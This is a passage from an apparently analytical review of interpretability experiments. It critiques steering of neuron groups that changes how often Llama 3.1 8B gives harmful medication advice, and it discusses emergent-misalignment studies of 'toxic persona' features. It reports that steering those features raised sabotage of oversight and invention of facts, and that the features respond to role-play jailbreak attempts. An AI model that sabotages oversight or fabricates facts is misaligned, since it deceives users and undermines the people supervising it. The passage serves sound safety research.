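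|---|---|---|---|
| C9 at 2 | 45 | below 0.000001 | yes |
| C3 at 0 | 44 | below 0.000001 | yes |
| C8 at 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | yes |
| C16 at 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | yes |
| C10 at 2 | 33 | 0.0003 | yes |
| C1 at 0 | 28 | 0.008 | no |
| C13 at 2 | 28 | 0.008 | no |
| C17 at 0 | 27 | 0.014 | no |
| C16 at 2 | 26 | 0.024 | no |

Four of the five surviving effects come from the groups in the main text. The fifth comes from C10, labelled "safety refusal trigger", which appears only in the appendix. Doubling C10 raised the harmful rate to 66% but also made 24% of the answers incoherent, the highest incoherence rate in the experiment.

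C1 had a higher rate of harmful answers at both strengths, but neither increase is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would count C1 at strength 0 and C13 at strength 2 as significant, but one more harmful answer among the 50 unsteered ones would have excluded both.

That fragility comes from using the same 50 unsteered answers in all 40 tests. If that sample contained unusually few harmful answers, every rise would look too large. The harmful rate was above the unsteered rate of 28% in 30 of the 40 settings, with a median of 39%. Either the unsteered rate was low by chance, or disturbing almost any of these groups makes harmful answers somewhat more likely. About 500 unsteered answers would narrow the interval to four percentage points on either side and help distinguish these explanations.

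Comparing each group at 0 with the same group at 2 avoids the shared sample and needs only 20 tests, with a limit of 0.0025. The same five groups pass: C3, C8, C9, C10 and C16. Their effects on this prompt are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the answers.

### Do the labels predict the effects?

ADAG's labels do not depend on the steering results, so the results can contradict them.

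C3 behaves as expected from its label, "pills safety redirect". Setting it to zero made harmful answers more common. Doubling it lowered the rate from 28% to 20%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 50 answers. C9 is active on the word "ridiculous" in the prompt and, judging by its label, promotes introductory words. Its large effect is consistent with that label, but a large effect in the opposite direction would have been too, because the label gives no basis for predicting how C9 affects harmful advice.

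C8 and C10 both do the opposite of what their labels suggest. With C8 ("medication safety deflection") removed, the model gave no harmful answers, but it should have given more if C8 steered it away from dangerous advice. Doubling C10 ("safety refusal trigger") more than doubled the harmful rate, which a refusal trigger should not do.

C16 is hard to assess because its description changes. It is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in the table but "medical pronouns" in the main text, which also suggests that it is responsible for following instructions in general. That general role would explain why the harmful answers stopped, but the paper reports no separate test of it.

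Nine of the 20 labels mention safety, caution or refusal. If all nine described their group's effect correctly, the harmful rate should be lower at 2 than at 0 for all nine groups. It was lower for five and higher for four, and several of the differences are only a few points. On this evidence, the labels are little better than chance at predicting whether steering will raise or lower the harmful rate.

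One likely reason is that the labels and the readout describe different things. ADAG's output profile covers the group's influence on the first token of the answer, but the judge evaluates the whole answer. A group could promote the opening words of a cautious reply and also be necessary for the model to engage with the question. Steering at every token position adds to the mismatch because it changes the neurons at positions where they may serve a different function.

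C8 and C16 at 0 were the only settings with no harmful answers and the only ones with no incoherent answers. The model may have given careful advice every time, but it may also have given the same short refusal 50 times or written fluent text that ignored the question. The judge would probably have marked any of these as harmless and coherent. Reading the 100 answers would show which happened, without another run.

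### How the groups were chosen and tested

The clustering did not use the harmful rates, so the groups were not defined using the outcome they were tested on, which is a strength of the design. Arora and colleagues call the five groups in the main table the "top-5" but don't say how they ranked them. C10 is not in the table, though it would rank third by the largest change in the harmful rate at either strength, with a rise of 38 points. C16, C8 and C1 are in the table, and each changed the rate by at most 28 points. Leaving out C10 also leaves out a second strong effect that contradicts its group's label.

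The paper reports no matched control groups, and the other ADAG groups are an imperfect substitute. The most useful is C5, which has 17 neurons to C3's 13. Setting either group to zero made 21% of the answers incoherent, but the harmful rate was 46% with C5 zeroed and 88% with C3 zeroed. General damage to the model therefore seems unlikely to explain all of C3's effect. The comparison does not show whether zeroing 13 other neurons from the same layers, equally active on this prompt, would have had as large an effect.

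The researchers also didn't hold out a prompt. They formed the groups from all the variants and measured the steering effects on the original prompt those variants came from. All 50 answers per setting come from that one prompt, so the intervals don't cover other questions about medication, and sampling 5,000 answers would not change that.

Arora and colleagues do offer some evidence from the variants. They correlated each group's attribution (its estimated influence on the start of the answer) with the harmful rate that Chowdhury and colleagues had measured for each variant. The correlation was −0.70 for C3 and +0.71 for C9, in line with the steering results. It was also negative for C8 (−0.57) and C16 (−0.41), so variants where these groups had more influence tended to produce fewer harmful answers, yet removing the groups from the original prompt eliminated harmful answers.

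The sign of the correlation matched the direction of the steering effect for 11 of the 20 groups. C5 had the strongest correlation, +0.74, but its harmful rate hardly differed between the two strengths (46% and 42%). The agreement for C3 and C9 is therefore weak confirmation. A group that responds to one word may only mark which variants contain that word, along with whatever else distinguishes those variants.

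### What the result supports

The experiment supports the claim that, on one prompt, changing any of five small groups of neurons changes how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives advice that one judge rates as harmful. The changes are very large for C3 and C9. The experiment does not establish that these groups have a larger effect than comparable neurons, that they have the same effect on other prompts, or that the labels for C8, C10 and C16 accurately describe what those groups do.

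A follow-up could test the remaining claims as follows:

1. Freeze the five groups, with one strength and one predicted direction for each. C8 and C10 need new labels first.
2. Use 40 medication questions that had no part in forming the groups and to which the unsteered model sometimes gives harmful answers.
3. For each group, steer 20 control groups of the same size, matched in layer and activation, at the same strength.
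4. Sample ten answers to each question in every condition, and calculate the standard errors over questions.
5. Have the judge also record whether each answer refuses, ignores the question or gives useful advice, and check a sample by hand.

With five groups, 100 control groups and an unsteered condition, this comes to 42,400 answers, which is feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters.

A much smaller run would help clarify what C8 and C16 do. The researcher could set each group to zero and ask 50 harmless questions, such as how to boil an egg. If the model stops answering those too, the group is needed for answering questions in general, and its effect on harmful advice is a side effect. If the model answers them normally but still refuses the pill question, the group has a more specific role. The researcher could check C9 in a similar way, because doubling C9 should do very little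 on prompts that don't activate it.

### The persona features study

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also steered a model towards and away from harmful answers, but they tested more of their claims on new data. The OpenAI study examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers wanted to know which sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o cause this change.

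They selected the features in three stages:

1. From 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the harmful training, averaged over nine fine-tuned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. For each of the 40, they chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten strongest features.

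Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts for all three stages and for the main results, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large and the ranking of the ten features is uncertain. But a large effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model does not normally give malicious answers to these prompts. They also found that steering against the features suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This test is partly separate, since the second and third stages used only the original model.

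The researchers named the features after selecting them. They called the strongest one "toxic persona", based on the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the answers of the steered model, which resembled a comically evil character. They gave three others the shared label "sarcastic persona". The decoder vectors of these three are more alike than those of random features, but the researchers report steering effects only for individual features, so there is no evidence of what the three do as a group.

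The toxic persona label had a stricter test than C8's label because the researchers checked a prediction based on it against new data. After seeing that the feature was active on attempts to make a chatbot drop its safeguards, they predicted that it would respond most to attempts that assign the chatbot a new character. The prediction held on 15,000 attempts from another dataset and 15,000 ordinary requests. The feature's peak activation separated the role-playing attempts from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96, and from other attempts with a score of 0.93, where chance is 0.5.

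Other checks gave more mixed results. When the researchers repeated the first stage on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and the three sarcastic features all ranked in the top 100, but two of the other six were outside the top 1,000. They did not repeat the steering stages this way. On three new evaluations of deceptive behaviour, steering with the toxic persona feature increased both sabotage of oversight and invention of facts, but not false claims about using tools.

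All of these results depend on one dictionary for one model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models and found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters that ignore safeguards. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, though a typical feature would have a smaller effect. Steering also brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. Finding the same kinds of feature in other models is evidence that they are not specific to OpenAI's dictionary.
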